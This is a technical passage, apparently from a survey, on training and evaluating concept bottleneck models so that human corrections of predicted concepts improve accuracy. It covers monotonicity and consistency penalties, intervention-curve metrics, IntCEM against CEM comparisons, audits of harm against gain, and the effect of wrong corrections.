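The endpoint loss covers only the case where every concept is correct. A person who checks two or three concepts leaves the model partway along the intervention curve, where predictions can be worse than at either end.

Suppose species A has a bill that is large for its body, and $f$ uses two concepts, "large bill" ($b$) and "large body" ($s$):

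$$z = 4b - 3s,$$

where a positive $z$ favours A. This is a sensible rule, because a large bill is less remarkable on a large bird. The next bird belongs to A and has both features, but the encoder misjudges the scale of the photograph and gives both concepts a score of 0.

| Corrected concepts | $b$ | $s$ | $z$ | Probability of A | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
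| Body only | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Bill only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Correcting both concepts more than halves the loss. But correcting only the body makes the model predict the wrong species with near certainty. The endpoint loss depends only on the last row, so it does not penalize this error.

Verghese and colleagues add a monotonicity penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the label loss. Let $S$ be the set of concepts already corrected, $i$ the next one, and $\ell_S$ the label loss with $S$ corrected. The penalty is

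$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\ 0)\big],$$

averaged over training examples and random choices of $S$ and $i$. The full training loss is

$$L = L_Y + \lambda_c L_C + \lambda_{\text{int}} L_{\text{int}} + \lambda_{\text{mono}} L_{\text{mono}}.$$

In the example, correcting the body first adds a penalty of $3.05 - 0.69 = 2.36$. Correcting the body after the bill adds a penalty of $0.31 - 0.02 = 0.29$, even though the final loss is still below its starting value. The other two steps lower the loss, so they add no penalty.

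Checking every step is impossible with many concepts, so the program samples five steps per batch of training images. It first picks how many concepts are already correct, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones at random. With 50 concepts, only one sampled step in 50 is a first correction, although users make first corrections most often. A builder who expects users to make few corrections could sample the early steps more often, but the experiments did not test this.

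#### The stop-gradient option

The penalty compares two losses, so training can reduce it by improving the later prediction or by making the earlier one worse. If the penalty's gradient reached the concept encoder, the encoder could distort the concept scores until corrections stopped raising the loss. The stop-gradient option prevents this by treating the predicted concepts as constants when computing that gradient. The penalty can then change only the side channel and $f$, while the ordinary losses still train the concept scores.

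On simulated data, the penalty significantly increased concept prediction error when its gradient reached the encoder. With the stop-gradient, the error did not change.

#### What each term changed

Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 hybrid CBMs on simulated data with five named concepts, few enough to test all 120 orders of correction. The endpoint loss made full correction beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still left the loss higher than before any correction. Adding the monotonicity penalty reduced the largest harm during correction by up to 99.7%. The penalty alone was less effective than the endpoint loss at making full correction beneficial. At moderate weights, accuracy without intervention changed by at most 0.043 percentage points.

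On CUB, they used 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tested 512 random orders for each. Without the endpoint loss or the monotonicity penalty, full correction raised the average label loss by about 0.02. With the endpoint loss alone, it lowered the label loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some point, and the largest such rise averaged 0.0054. Adding the monotonicity penalty reduced the share of these orders to 51.4% and the average largest rise to 0.0004. Accuracy without intervention was about 78% for all three kinds of model.

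The concept error on CUB rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with the endpoint loss and was 0.146 with both terms. The endpoint loss cannot change the concept scores directly, because the true values replace them. It probably gives the concepts larger weights in $f$, which increases the ordinary label loss's effect on the scores.

These harms are very small. A rise of 0.0054 in the loss lowers the probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value, and the count of harmful orders includes any rise above 0.00000001. The benefits are just as small, since 50 correct answers lower the loss by only 0.0019. The concept labels are a likely reason. This experiment used the original annotations of each photograph, and Shin and colleagues had already found that correcting those did not reduce the error. The results show that the two terms can remove harm, but give little evidence about whether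 they produce a model that benefits much from help.

The monotonicity penalty could even work against that. A label predictor that ignores the concepts has a penalty of zero, because no correction changes its prediction, while an ideal label predictor can have a positive penalty. Suppose 90% of species A and 10% of species B have red wings, both species are equally common, and the encoder gets no information about the wings. Correcting the wing colour should move the probability of the likelier species from 50% to 90%. This lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33, but it raises the loss for the one bird in ten with a wing colour unusual for its species.

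Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the likelier species once it has the wing colour. With an endpoint weight of 1, the part of the training loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-0.9 \ln q - 0.1\,(1 + \lambda_{\text{mono}}) \ln(1 - q)$$

for any $q$ of at least 0.5. Without the penalty, the best value is $q = 0.9$. With $\lambda_{\text{mono}} = 1$ it falls to 0.82, and from $\lambda_{\text{mono}} = 8$ upwards it is 0.5, so the best strategy is to disregard the wing colour. The CUB experiment used a weight of 100. Real models have many concepts, and the effect disappears if every bird of a species has the same concept values. But with noisy or incomplete concepts, a builder should check that the penalty has not flattened the whole intervention curve along with its dips.

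### Penalising disagreement between the two predictions

TRACE, the model for tracking brain tumours on MRI scans, has a penalty that does not depend on the label. The model compares two scans of the same patient and classifies the outcome as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progression. Its encoder predicts measurements of the tumour, such as its volume on each scan. Fixed rules then calculate percentage changes and flags, such as whether the volume grew by at least 40%. The model receives the time between the scans and whether there is a new lesion as known values.

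During training, a program replaces each predicted measurement with its true value with probability $p_{\text{int}}$, as in RandInt, and recalculates the percentages and flags. The probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the first 15 epochs. If $\hat{y}$ is the prediction before the replacement and $\tilde{y}$ the one after it, the consistency penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$L_{\text{IC}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y} \,\|\, \tilde{y}) = \sum_j \hat{y}_j \ln \frac{\hat{y}_j}{\tilde{y}_j},$$

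which is zero when the two predictions are identical. It has a weight of 0.5 in the training loss. Tarek and colleagues intend it to make the model behave consistently on predicted and corrected values.

They tested the penalty by retraining without it. Macro F1, which averages the scores for the four outcomes so that rare ones count equally, fell from 0.696 to 0.354. Both figures are for predictions without intervention, so they do not measure receptiveness. They also come from one of five splits of a dataset with only 361 pairs of scans. The full model did best on that split, and its average over all five was 0.477.

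#### Why random corrections lowered the score

An appendix to the paper reports macro F1 after replacing up to six concepts with their true values. The ordered rule ranks the concepts by how much replacing each one alone improves the score.

| Concepts replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Random | 0.481 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.392 |

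Tarek and colleagues attribute the fall under random corrections to inconsistencies among the concepts. The concepts are interdependent, so correcting only some of them can leave measurements, percentages and flags that contradict one another.

Correcting a single measurement can also do harm when two errors cancel out. Suppose a tumour grew from 10 to 15 cm³, an increase of 50%, and the encoder predicts 8 and 12 cm³. Both predictions are too low, but they also give an increase of 50%, so the model correctly flags progression. If a doctor corrects only the first volume, the increase becomes $(12 - 10)/10 = 20\%$ and the model no longer flags progression.

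Training may not have prepared the model for every kind of correction in the test. During training, the simulated replacements changed only the measurements and recalculated everything else. If the test also replaced percentages or flags directly, $f$ received combinations that never occurred in training, such as a correct flag with a wrong volume.

The true concepts also don't fully determine the labels. When Tarek and colleagues applied the clinical rules to the true values, macro F1 was only 0.346. The doctors who assigned the labels probably also considered factors such as steroid treatment and the patient's general condition. A model that has learned to predict these labels from its own concept estimates can therefore lose accuracy when those estimates are corrected.

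The flat row for ordered corrections is harder to explain. Even the variation between splits stayed the same, which suggests the replacements changed almost no predictions. Replacing six of the 18 concepts could have had little or no effect. Three of them, the absolute changes in tumour size, had no influence on the output. Two more, the time between scans and the new-lesion flag, already had their true values, and the flag for growth in volume was right in 99% of cases. If replacing any of the other concepts alone lowered the score, the ranking would put these six first and the row would be flat.

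However, this explanation contradicts the paper's main results, in which the ordered curve rises over the first five corrections and averages 0.576 across one to eight corrections. If a single correction could raise the score that much, the ordered row in the appendix should have risen too, and Tarek and colleagues do not explain the difference. The higher figure is also optimistic because they ranked the concepts on the test patients. The fall under random corrections is more reliable because it appears in both sets of results.

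#### Whether the penalty can train a model to disregard help

A penalty on disagreement between the predictions before and after intervention can, in principle, fall to zero because the predicted concepts are already correct, which is the desirable outcome, or because $f$ gives the same answer whatever the concepts are. The monotonicity penalty has the same weakness, but it doesn't penalize corrections that improve the prediction, whereas the consistency penalty penalizes every change.

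Suppose the tumour has progressed, but the model gives progression a probability of 0.2 and stable disease 0.8. A correction reverses this to 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 1.36.$$

If the correction had left the wrong answer in place, the penalty would have been zero. The divergence is largest when the new prediction gives almost no probability to an answer the model previously assigned a high probability. A useful correction of a serious mistake should change the prediction in this way.

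The rest of the training loss only partly offsets this. In the published formula, the label loss applies to the prediction before replacement, so the consistency penalty is the only term that involves the prediction after it. The label loss still requires $f$ to get some information from the concepts, because TRACE has no side channel. The penalty can also help by pulling the prediction before replacement towards the one after it, which trains the encoder to produce what a correction would have supplied.

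TRACE does use its concepts. Moving a concept from a low to a high value shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 0.1 for ten of the 18 concepts. In one patient, correcting two tumour volumes correctly changed the prediction from complete response to progression. Random corrections, however, made the score considerably worse. The model therefore responds badly to some partial corrections, and a penalty that treats good and bad changes alike is poorly suited to fixing that.

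Someone who wants to keep the penalty could add a label loss on the corrected prediction to reward changing to the right answer. They could also stop the penalty's gradient from passing through the corrected prediction, which would then be a fixed target for the uncorrected one. The TRACE experiments do not compare intervention curves with and without the penalty, so they do not show whether it makes the model more or less receptive.

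## Measuring the gain with intervention against the loss without it

Training for intervention can make a model more accurate when a person corrects its concepts and less accurate when nobody does. To judge this trade-off, a builder has to compare models with different numbers of concepts corrected, and separate the effect of the training method from the effects of the architecture, the order in which concepts are corrected, and chance.

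### What to measure

Let $A(m)$ be label accuracy after a program replaces a share $m$ of the concept groups with their true values. Two differences matter:

$$\text{gain from own start} = A(m) - A(0), \qquad \text{lead over baseline} = A(m) - A_{\text{base}}(m).$$

A model's improvement over its own accuracy without intervention measures its receptiveness, while comparing models' accuracy after intervention shows which is better to use with that much help. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Measuring What Matters* reports both the improvement and the difference between the model's accuracy after intervention and that of a fixed predictor. The fixed predictor can be an ordinary network that nobody can correct, which is a suitable baseline for deciding whether to use a CBM at all. To compare training methods, the baseline should be a model that receives the same corrections.

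Concept accuracy needs to be measured separately, because people read the concept predictions to decide what to correct. The right-hand end of the curve doesn't reflect those predictions, since every concept there has been set to its true value.

The baseline should have the same architecture as the model under test. In the 2023 CelebA experiment, an IntCEM with all concepts corrected was 40.6 percentage points more accurate than a jointly trained plain CBM with sigmoid scores. But a CEM trained with RandInt was 18.7 points ahead of that CBM, so almost half of the difference does not come from IntCEM's training.

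The comparison also needs both models to use the same rule for choosing which concepts to correct at test time. With a quarter of CUB's concept groups corrected, the IntCEM reached 88.53% accuracy when the groups were chosen at random, and the CEM reached 88.56% when the least certain concepts were corrected first, so changing the rule improved accuracy about as much as changing the training method.

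Several random seeds are necessary because some models' results vary a great deal from seed to seed. With every CelebA concept corrected, joint CBMs that use logits averaged 30.75%, with a standard deviation of 9.89 points over five seeds. A single run could have made them look much better or much worse than the sigmoid version, which scored 29.38%.

It is also better to test on more than one dataset. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers on CBMs and found that 72 used CUB, a set of bird photographs, so a method can easily end up tuned to the quirks of that dataset.

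### What the area under the curve hides

The normalised area under an intervention curve averages over every step, including the one before any intervention, so a model can score well without being receptive.

For example, on the CUB task with seven concept groups, the joint CBM with logits averages about 60.9% accuracy across 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% replacement, while the independent CBM averages about 55.4%. The logit model has the higher average even though correct interventions made it less accurate at every level measured. The independent model improved by almost 25 points with intervention but started much lower.

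A model can also reach a good average by starting lower and gaining more from intervention. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a CEM with a version that updates the other concepts after each correction. The CEM starts slightly higher, at 42.36% against 41.85%, but averages 44.30% along the curve, against 53.34% for the other model. Subtracting the starting accuracy from the average gives an average gain of about 2 points for the CEM and 11 for the other model, which describes the difference better than the averages alone.

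Even the average gain doesn't show the shape of the curve. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, jointly trained CBMs with soft scores show pronounced dips in the middle of the curve when the program corrects groups in random order. High accuracy near the end can offset such a dip in the average, but it doesn't help a person who stops in the middle.

The area also gives the last correction as much weight as the first. A curve for CUB's 28 groups has 29 points, counting the start. If people never correct more than three groups, 25 of those points describe situations that don't occur. A builder who knows roughly how much help to expect can weight the points accordingly:

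$$\bar{A} = \sum_j w_j A_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the accuracy after $j$ groups and $w_j$ is the share of cases that receive that many corrections.

This choice affects training as well as reporting. In the 2023 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues selected each task's IntCEM by the area under its validation curve. That favours a setting that loses some accuracy without intervention but improves more as interventions accumulate, even if most users will never intervene enough to benefit.

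### IntCEM against CEM

The comparison between IntCEM and CEM meets most of these requirements. The models have the same architecture apart from IntCEM's small policy network, and both train with random replacement at a probability of 0.25. The results below are averages over five seeds, with the same random choice of concepts at test time. Results are AUC for the digit tasks and accuracy for the others, all in percent.

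| Task | Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | IntCEM | 92.07 | 93.78 | 95.70 | 97.51 | 99.51 |
| | CEM | 90.13 | 91.66 | 93.36 | 95.01 | 96.68 |
| MNIST-Add-Incomplete | IntCEM | 89.43 | 90.88 | 92.07 | 93.48 | 94.99 |
| | CEM | 86.61 | 88.22 | 89.13 | 90.35 | 91.53 |
| CUB | IntCEM | 78.03 | 88.53 | 96.14 | 98.98 | 99.90 |
| | CEM | 79.00 | 84.08 | 89.66 | 93.95 | 96.75 |
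| CUB-Incomplete | IntCEM | 74.70 | 78.34 | 85.86 | 91.74 | 96.52 |
| | CEM | 75.52 | 77.83 | 82.32 | 86.93 | 91.47 |
| CelebA | IntCEM | 38.09 | 42.25 | 52.01 | 56.99 | 70.02 |
| | CEM | 31.04 | 33.27 | 38.82 | 41.59 | 48.10 |

Subtracting the CEM's result from the IntCEM's gives the lead in percentage points:

| Task | No intervention | 25% replaced | 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | +1.94 | +2.12 | +2.83 |
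| MNIST-Add-Incomplete | +2.82 | +2.66 | +3.46 |
| CUB | −0.97 | +4.45 | +3.15 |
| CUB-Incomplete | −0.82 | +0.51 | +5.05 |
| CelebA | +7.05 | +8.98 | +21.92 |

On CUB, the IntCEM is slightly less accurate than the CEM without intervention but overtakes it with intervention. Intervening on a quarter of the concept groups removes 48% of the IntCEM's errors and 24% of the CEM's. The IntCEM's lead is smaller with intervention on all the groups than on half of them, because by then it is almost perfect and has little room left to improve.

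On CelebA, the IntCEM leads the CEM by 7.05 points before any intervention and by 8.98 points with a quarter of the concepts replaced, so 79% of that lead was there from the start. Replacing all the concepts improves the IntCEM by 31.93 points and the CEM by 17.06. This adds 14.87 points to the initial lead, which then makes up only 32% of the total. Someone who expects to correct one or two of the six concepts would therefore choose the IntCEM mainly because it is more accurate without intervention.

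The digit tasks give little evidence of greater receptiveness. About two thirds of the final lead on MNIST-Add existed before any correction. On MNIST-Add-Incomplete, the CEM gained slightly more from the first quarter of corrections, 1.61 points compared with 1.45.

The better evidence for receptiveness comes from comparing an IntCEM given random corrections with a CEM given corrections chosen by Skyline, the selection rule that uses the true label. With three quarters of CUB's concept groups corrected, the IntCEM reached 98.98% and the CEM 96.96%. With half of CelebA's concepts corrected, the IntCEM reached 52.01% and the CEM 48.56%. On CUB, the IntCEM scored lower than the CEM before any corrections, so a better start cannot explain its lead there.

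### How much help makes IntCEM worthwhile on CUB

Suppose a share $q$ of the photographs gets a quarter of its groups replaced and the rest get no help. On average, IntCEM loses 0.97 points on the photographs without help and wins 4.45 on the others. The two models are equally accurate overall when

$$4.45\,q = 0.97\,(1 - q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.97}{0.97 + 4.45} \approx 0.18.$$

If a person intervened on 180 out of 1,000 photographs, IntCEM would identify about eight more birds correctly among those 180 and about eight fewer among the other 820. IntCEM is more accurate overall when people intervene on more than 18% of photographs.

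The calculation assumes that every correction is right, that people choose the groups at random, that all mistakes are equally serious, and that the photographs people help with are typical. In practice, people would probably help with the difficult ones, for which the lead could be larger or smaller than 4.45 points.

The order of correction makes little difference here. If the program corrects the least certain concepts first in both models, the lead at 25% is 4.81 points and the break-even falls to about 17%. Variation between seeds matters more. The starting accuracies have standard deviations of about 0.6 points over five seeds, so the true starting gap could plausibly be from almost zero to nearly two points. That puts the break-even between roughly zero and 30%.

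The result also depends on the task and on how many groups people correct. On CUB-Incomplete, the same calculation gives 62% when people correct a quarter of the groups and 19% when they correct half. On CelebA and the digit tasks, IntCEM performs better even without corrections, so there is no loss to recover.

Intervening on a quarter of CUB's concept groups means answering seven questions about one bird, which is a lot. If IntCEM gained on the CEM at an even rate over those seven corrections, it would catch up after about 1.3 groups. A person who checks only the wing colour would then do about equally well with either model.

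The break-even leaves out the value of the person's time, which is the same for both models but matters when deciding how much help to provide. *Measuring What Matters* proposes a measure for systems that handle routine cases and pass the rest to people:

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of cases decided by the model} - \text{average share of concepts checked}.$$

The first term counts only if the model's decisions meet a chosen accuracy target. At the 18% break-even, people check a quarter of the groups in 18% of the cases, or 4.5% of all groups. If the model could then decide 40% of the cases at the target accuracy, the net saving would be 35.5% of the work. The formula can also give more weight to concepts that take longer to check.

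### How the rollout weight moves the trade-off

IntCEM's rollout weight sets how strongly training rewards the policy for imitating Skyline. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy without intervention and on the mean concept AUC, both in percent.

| Model | CUB accuracy | CUB concept AUC | CelebA accuracy | CelebA concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 79.00 | 94.46 | 31.04 | 85.28 |
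| IntCEM, weight 0.1 | 77.79 | 93.39 | 30.66 | 85.35 |
| IntCEM, weight 1 | 78.03 | 92.51 | 32.89 | 86.46 |
| IntCEM, weight 5 | 76.20 | 89.63 | 38.09 | 88.25 |

On CUB, raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowers accuracy by 1.83 points and concept AUC by 2.88. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that a higher weight encourages the model to depend more on interventions, which allows more mistakes in the concepts and labels it predicts without interventions.

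That explanation does not fit CelebA, where both accuracy and concept AUC rise with the weight. The rollout loss may put extra information about the label into the concept vectors. This would help on CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete, but on CUB, where the set is complete, it may take up capacity needed for predicting the concepts. The experiments do not test either explanation.

The weight also affects the CelebA comparison. IntCEM's starting lead of 7.05 points comes from the version with a weight of 5. With a weight of 1, the lead would have been 1.85 points.

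In a separate test on CUB with weights from 0 to 10, every IntCEM, even the one with a weight of 0, overtook a CEM within five interventions. The IntCEMs used their learned policies, and the CEM used the hand-designed CooP rule. Accuracy without intervention remained competitive except at a weight of 10. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore recommend a weight between 0.1 and 5. A builder who expects few interventions has no reason to start near the top of that range. The paper also recommends putting more effort into tuning the weight of the concept loss, because the results were more sensitive to it.

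#### A larger loss in the 2025 experiments

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained both models again for their 2025 paper on MixCEM, using three seeds and six tasks. The table gives their accuracy without intervention and their concept AUC, both in percent.

| Task | CEM accuracy | IntCEM accuracy | CEM concept AUC | IntCEM concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.67 | 73.33 | 89.60 | 84.34 |
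| CUB-Incomplete | 74.42 | 72.61 | 89.35 | 88.02 |
| AwA2 | 91.07 | 89.52 | 94.84 | 84.28 |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 90.12 | 88.65 | 96.04 | 95.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.05 | 78.48 | 73.67 | 66.79 |
| CelebA | 34.89 | 36.93 | 87.79 | 88.08 |

IntCEM was less accurate on five of the six tasks. On CUB it was 3.34 points behind, more than three times the gap in 2023, and its lead on CelebA fell from about seven points to two. On AwA2 its label accuracy was only 1.55 points lower, but its concept AUC fell by over ten points, so people who use that model would see considerably worse concept predictions.

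The later experiments again selected settings by the area under the validation curve, which may have favoured versions that were less accurate without intervention. IntCEM was still the best of the existing models under random interventions. But because it started further behind, people would have to help with a much larger share of the photographs to make up for its lower accuracy on the others. If both models gained as much from a quarter of the corrections as they did in 2023, IntCEM would then lead by 2.08 points, and the share needed on CUB would be about 62%.

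MixCEM shows that receptiveness does not always require such a large loss of accuracy without interventions. It performed about as well as IntCEM or better after interventions. Its accuracy without them was almost the same as the CEM's on CUB (76.54%) and matched it on CUB-Incomplete, but was 1.1 to 1.4 points lower on both AwA2 tasks and CIFAR-10. MixCEM's training uses a term similar to the endpoint loss instead of simulated sequences.

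### Auditing the corrections themselves

A model's accuracy after intervention combines the quality of its starting prediction with its response to the correction. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, tried to separate the two. For every correction, they measured the change in the label loss, $\Delta\ell$, and averaged the increases and decreases separately:

$$H = \mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta\ell, 0)], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\max(-\Delta\ell, 0)].$$

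$H$ is the harm and $G$ is the useful gain, so the average loss after correction equals the starting loss plus $H$ minus $G$.

Suppose four corrections change the loss by −0.6, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.3. Averaged over all four, the harm is 0.1 and the useful gain is 0.2, so the loss falls by 0.1. If another model's loss changed by half as much each time, its harm would be 0.05, but its average loss would also fall by only 0.05. Comparing the two models by harm alone would favor the second, even though correcting it helps less.

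Verghese and colleagues measure harm relative to a model's own loss before correction, so a model that starts with a higher loss can also score lower on harm without making better predictions after correction.

#### What the audit found about penalties on harm

Lai and colleagues first applied this to training methods that aim to reduce harm. On three collections of breast ultrasound images, they compared training on the average loss over possible corrections with training on the worst case. They trained 336 models and compared their responses from the same starting predictions. Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced useful gain by more, so the label loss after correction was higher every time.

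In a repeat of Verghese and colleagues' CUB experiment, the monotonicity penalty again reduced the largest harm during partial correction, but it also raised the label loss before, during and after correction. Both effects appeared in all 80 concept sets. After each model's confidence was recalibrated, the increase in loss was about 0.005 throughout, and most of the apparent reduction in harm came from the higher loss before correction.

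Lai and colleagues reproduced the rest with a much simpler change. They took the models trained with the endpoint loss alone and multiplied the effect of every correction by one fixed number, typically about 0.13. These models had the same maximum harm as the models trained with the penalty, and a lower label loss before, during and after correction. This supports the concern that the penalty flattens the intervention curve.

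In the models trained with the penalty, corrections that lowered the average loss accounted for 83% of the penalty remaining on the training images. Penalty weights of 1 and 3 achieved only 10% and 28% of the reduction in harm achieved with the original weight of 100, but they did not measurably raise the loss after partial correction.

#### IntCEM from a shared start

The audit then asked whether IntCEM's corrections are more useful than a CEM's when both start from the same prediction. It used two datasets:

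- BUS-BRA contains breast ultrasound images, of which the audit used 732 cases. The label is benign or malignant, and the concepts are six descriptive fields, such as the shape and margin of the lesion. Two specialists labelled the fields, and a third resolved their disagreements. Four data splits and six seeds for each of the two models gave 48 training runs.
- The CUB task used 50 concepts at a time and fixed image features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. Ten concept sets and three seeds for each of the two models gave 60 training runs.

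On each dataset, the CEMs and IntCEMs used the same encoder, vectors of 16 numbers, a linear label predictor and random replacement with a probability of 0.25 during training. The IntCEMs also used a learned policy and a rollout loss, with the default settings from the public code.

For the main comparison, Lai and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Take the CEM's label logits before intervention, $b$, as the starting point for both models.
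2. For each set of corrected concepts $S$, calculate the change $r(S)$ that the correction makes to each model's own logits.
3. Fit one scale $\beta$ per model on separate calibration data, so that both models cause the same harm there. The target was half the harm of the less harmful model at its own best scale.
4. Add the scaled change to the shared start, $z = b + \beta\,r(S)$, and compare the label losses on the evaluation images.

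On BUS-BRA, the corrections covered all 62 ways of replacing some but not all of the six fields. On CUB, each correction replaced one concept. Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison twice, once from the IntCEM's starting predictions and once from each model's own. The table gives the IntCEM's label loss after correction minus the CEM's, so a negative number means the IntCEM had the lower loss.

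| Starting predictions | BUS-BRA | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| CEM's for both | +0.0427 | +0.000018 |
| IntCEM's for both | −0.0492 | −0.000039 |
| Each model's own | −0.3142 | +0.0152 |
| Difference before correction, own starts | −0.2997 | +0.0153 |

On BUS-BRA, the CEM's corrections were more useful than the IntCEM's in all six seeds when measured from the CEM's start, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.068 for the difference. From the IntCEM's start, the IntCEM's corrections were more useful. The order also reversed between starts on CUB, but both differences were far below 0.0005, the margin Lai and colleagues had set in advance for treating models as equivalent. They conclude that the main comparison gives no evidence that IntCEM's training widens the range of useful corrections from a fixed start.

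The reversal suggests that each model's corrections work best from its own predictions, plausibly because a correction undoes a particular mistake. If the IntCEM misjudged a lesion's margin and the CEM did not, the IntCEM's correction changes the logits to fix an error the CEM didn't make. Starting both models' corrections from the same predictions therefore puts one model at a disadvantage, and the audit is no stronger evidence that the CEM's corrections are better than that the IntCEM's are.

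On BUS-BRA, IntCEM had a much lower loss than the CEM when each model began from its own starting point, but 95% of the difference was there before any correction. The starting loss was 0.98 for the CEM and 0.68 for IntCEM. Always giving both diagnoses a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.69, so IntCEM was barely better than that and the CEM was worse. Models this weak are a poor basis for a general conclusion about useful corrections.

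#### How far this conflicts with the 2023 results

The audit is compatible with the 2023 accuracy figures because the two mainly address different questions. A builder chooses a whole model, including its starting predictions, so the relevant comparison for that choice starts each model from its own predictions. On CelebA, the two studies' results are consistent when there are few interventions, since most of IntCEM's early lead was already present before any intervention.

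The results on CUB are harder to reconcile. In 2023, IntCEM started behind the CEM and overtook it, which requires a better response to corrections. In the audit it also started behind, with a loss of 0.662 against 0.646, but hardly caught up. Even without the rescaling, its loss after partial correction was 0.012 higher than the CEM's. Its share of harmful correction orders was 12.6 percentage points lower, so it would have looked like a success if Lai and colleagues had measured only harm.

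Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The 2023 experiments trained the whole image network and corrected entire groups of concepts, using concept labels that were the same for every bird of a species. The audit kept the image features fixed and followed Verghese and colleagues' CUB setup, in which corrections had very little effect on any model. Its main CUB test replaced one concept out of 50, whereas the 25% point in the 2023 results corresponds to seven groups out of 28. The audit also measured loss instead of accuracy, and its rescaling removes any advantage from responding more strongly to corrections.

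The 2023 lead on CUB therefore still holds for models trained and corrected in that way. But the audit casts doubt on whether IntCEM learns a general ability to use corrections well, since that ability should also have appeared on noisier concepts and a second dataset. Applying the audit's before-and-after split to the 2023 models, with whole groups corrected and no rescaling, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the measurement.

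## When the person is wrong or the input is unfamiliar

The training methods described so far replace predicted concepts with true values, and so do nearly all of the tests. This training therefore doesn't teach a model to discount wrong values. In most of these methods, a concept's vector still depends on the image after an intervention, which causes problems when the image is unlike anything in the training data.

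### Why true replacements make errors costly

RandInt inserts only true values, so a score of exactly 1 during training always means that the concept is present. The label predictor $f$ therefore does best by treating that score as certain.

A person's answer is weaker evidence than that. Suppose a well-calibrated encoder gives "red wings" a probability of 0.05, and a person who is right 80% of the time says that the wings are red. If their errors are independent, the odds that the wings really are red are

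$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 0.21,$$

or a probability of about 17%. The intervention sets it to 100%. Replacing whole groups makes this worse, because a person who picks the wrong wing colour enters two wrong values, one for the colour they chose and one for the real colour.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested wrong interventions in 2023. Their CEM withstood a few errors, but IntCEM's accuracy fell sharply after a handful, and fell faster when its own policy chose the concepts. The policy learns to pick the concepts whose true values most help the label prediction, and wrong values for those concepts are likely to do the most damage. The policy is therefore risky when the person intervening is unreliable.

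In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) found a similar link between gains from correct values and losses from wrong ones in a different kind of model. They study "concept integrity", which is high when the filters (pattern detectors inside the image network) that support a concept form one coherent group. Their model, LDCBM, is a plain CBM with an extra training term that makes filters respond alike within a group and differently across groups. On three image datasets, correct concept values raised LDCBM's accuracy more than a CEM's, and replacing every concept with a wrong value lowered it more.

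Huang and colleagues associate this stronger response with higher integrity, but their scores only partly support that. On CelebA, the plain CBM had the lowest integrity score of the three models (0.34, against 0.37 for the CEM and 0.40 for LDCBM), yet it responded to correct values at least as strongly as LDCBM. A simpler explanation is that LDCBM and the plain CBM both represent a concept by a single number, which an intervention overwrites completely. In a CEM, even a wrongly selected vector still carries information from the image, which can reduce the effect of the error. Each curve also comes from a single training run.

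### Perfect and imperfect help on the same task

*Measuring What Matters* compares perfect and imperfect help under controlled conditions. The task is to tell two types of fictional robot apart by their body parts. The images are only 32 pixels wide, too small for the concept encoder to detect knees better than chance. A program corrects concepts for the robots whose label is most likely to change, using either the true values or those of a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept.

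The plain CBM's label predictor trains on true concept labels, as in independent training. The CEM trains with RandInt at a replacement probability of 0.25. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds. The first concept set comes from the rule that generates the labels. The second set lists the foot shapes in the training images, so it leaves out four of the ten shapes in the test images.

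| Model and concept set | No help | One concept, perfect | One concept, expert | All concepts, perfect | All concepts, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, rule's concepts | 84.5 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| CEM, rule's concepts | 84.2 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 89.2 | 84.6 |
| CBM, missing foot shapes | 77.6 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 85.7 | 80.5 |
| CEM, missing foot shapes | 85.8 | 88.0 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 84.5 |

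With the rule's concepts, correcting every concept perfectly raises the CBM's accuracy by 7.5 points and the CEM's by 5.0. Replacing the perfect helper with the expert lowers the CBM's accuracy by 6.0 points and the CEM's by 4.6. The CBM is more sensitive to errors but still ends up more accurate. With the foot shapes missing, the CEM is more accurate throughout, but it does better with no help than with an expert who answers every question.

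Accuracy also falls when the expert corrects more than one concept. With the rule's concepts, the CBM reaches 88.6% after at most one correction, 86.6% after at most three and 86.0% after all seven. The knees need correcting most often, and an expert who is right 80% of the time is much better on them than the encoder, which predicts them at chance. Further corrections probably overwrite concepts that the encoder already predicts more accurately than the expert. The chance that all seven of the expert's answers are right is only $0.8^7$, or 21%.

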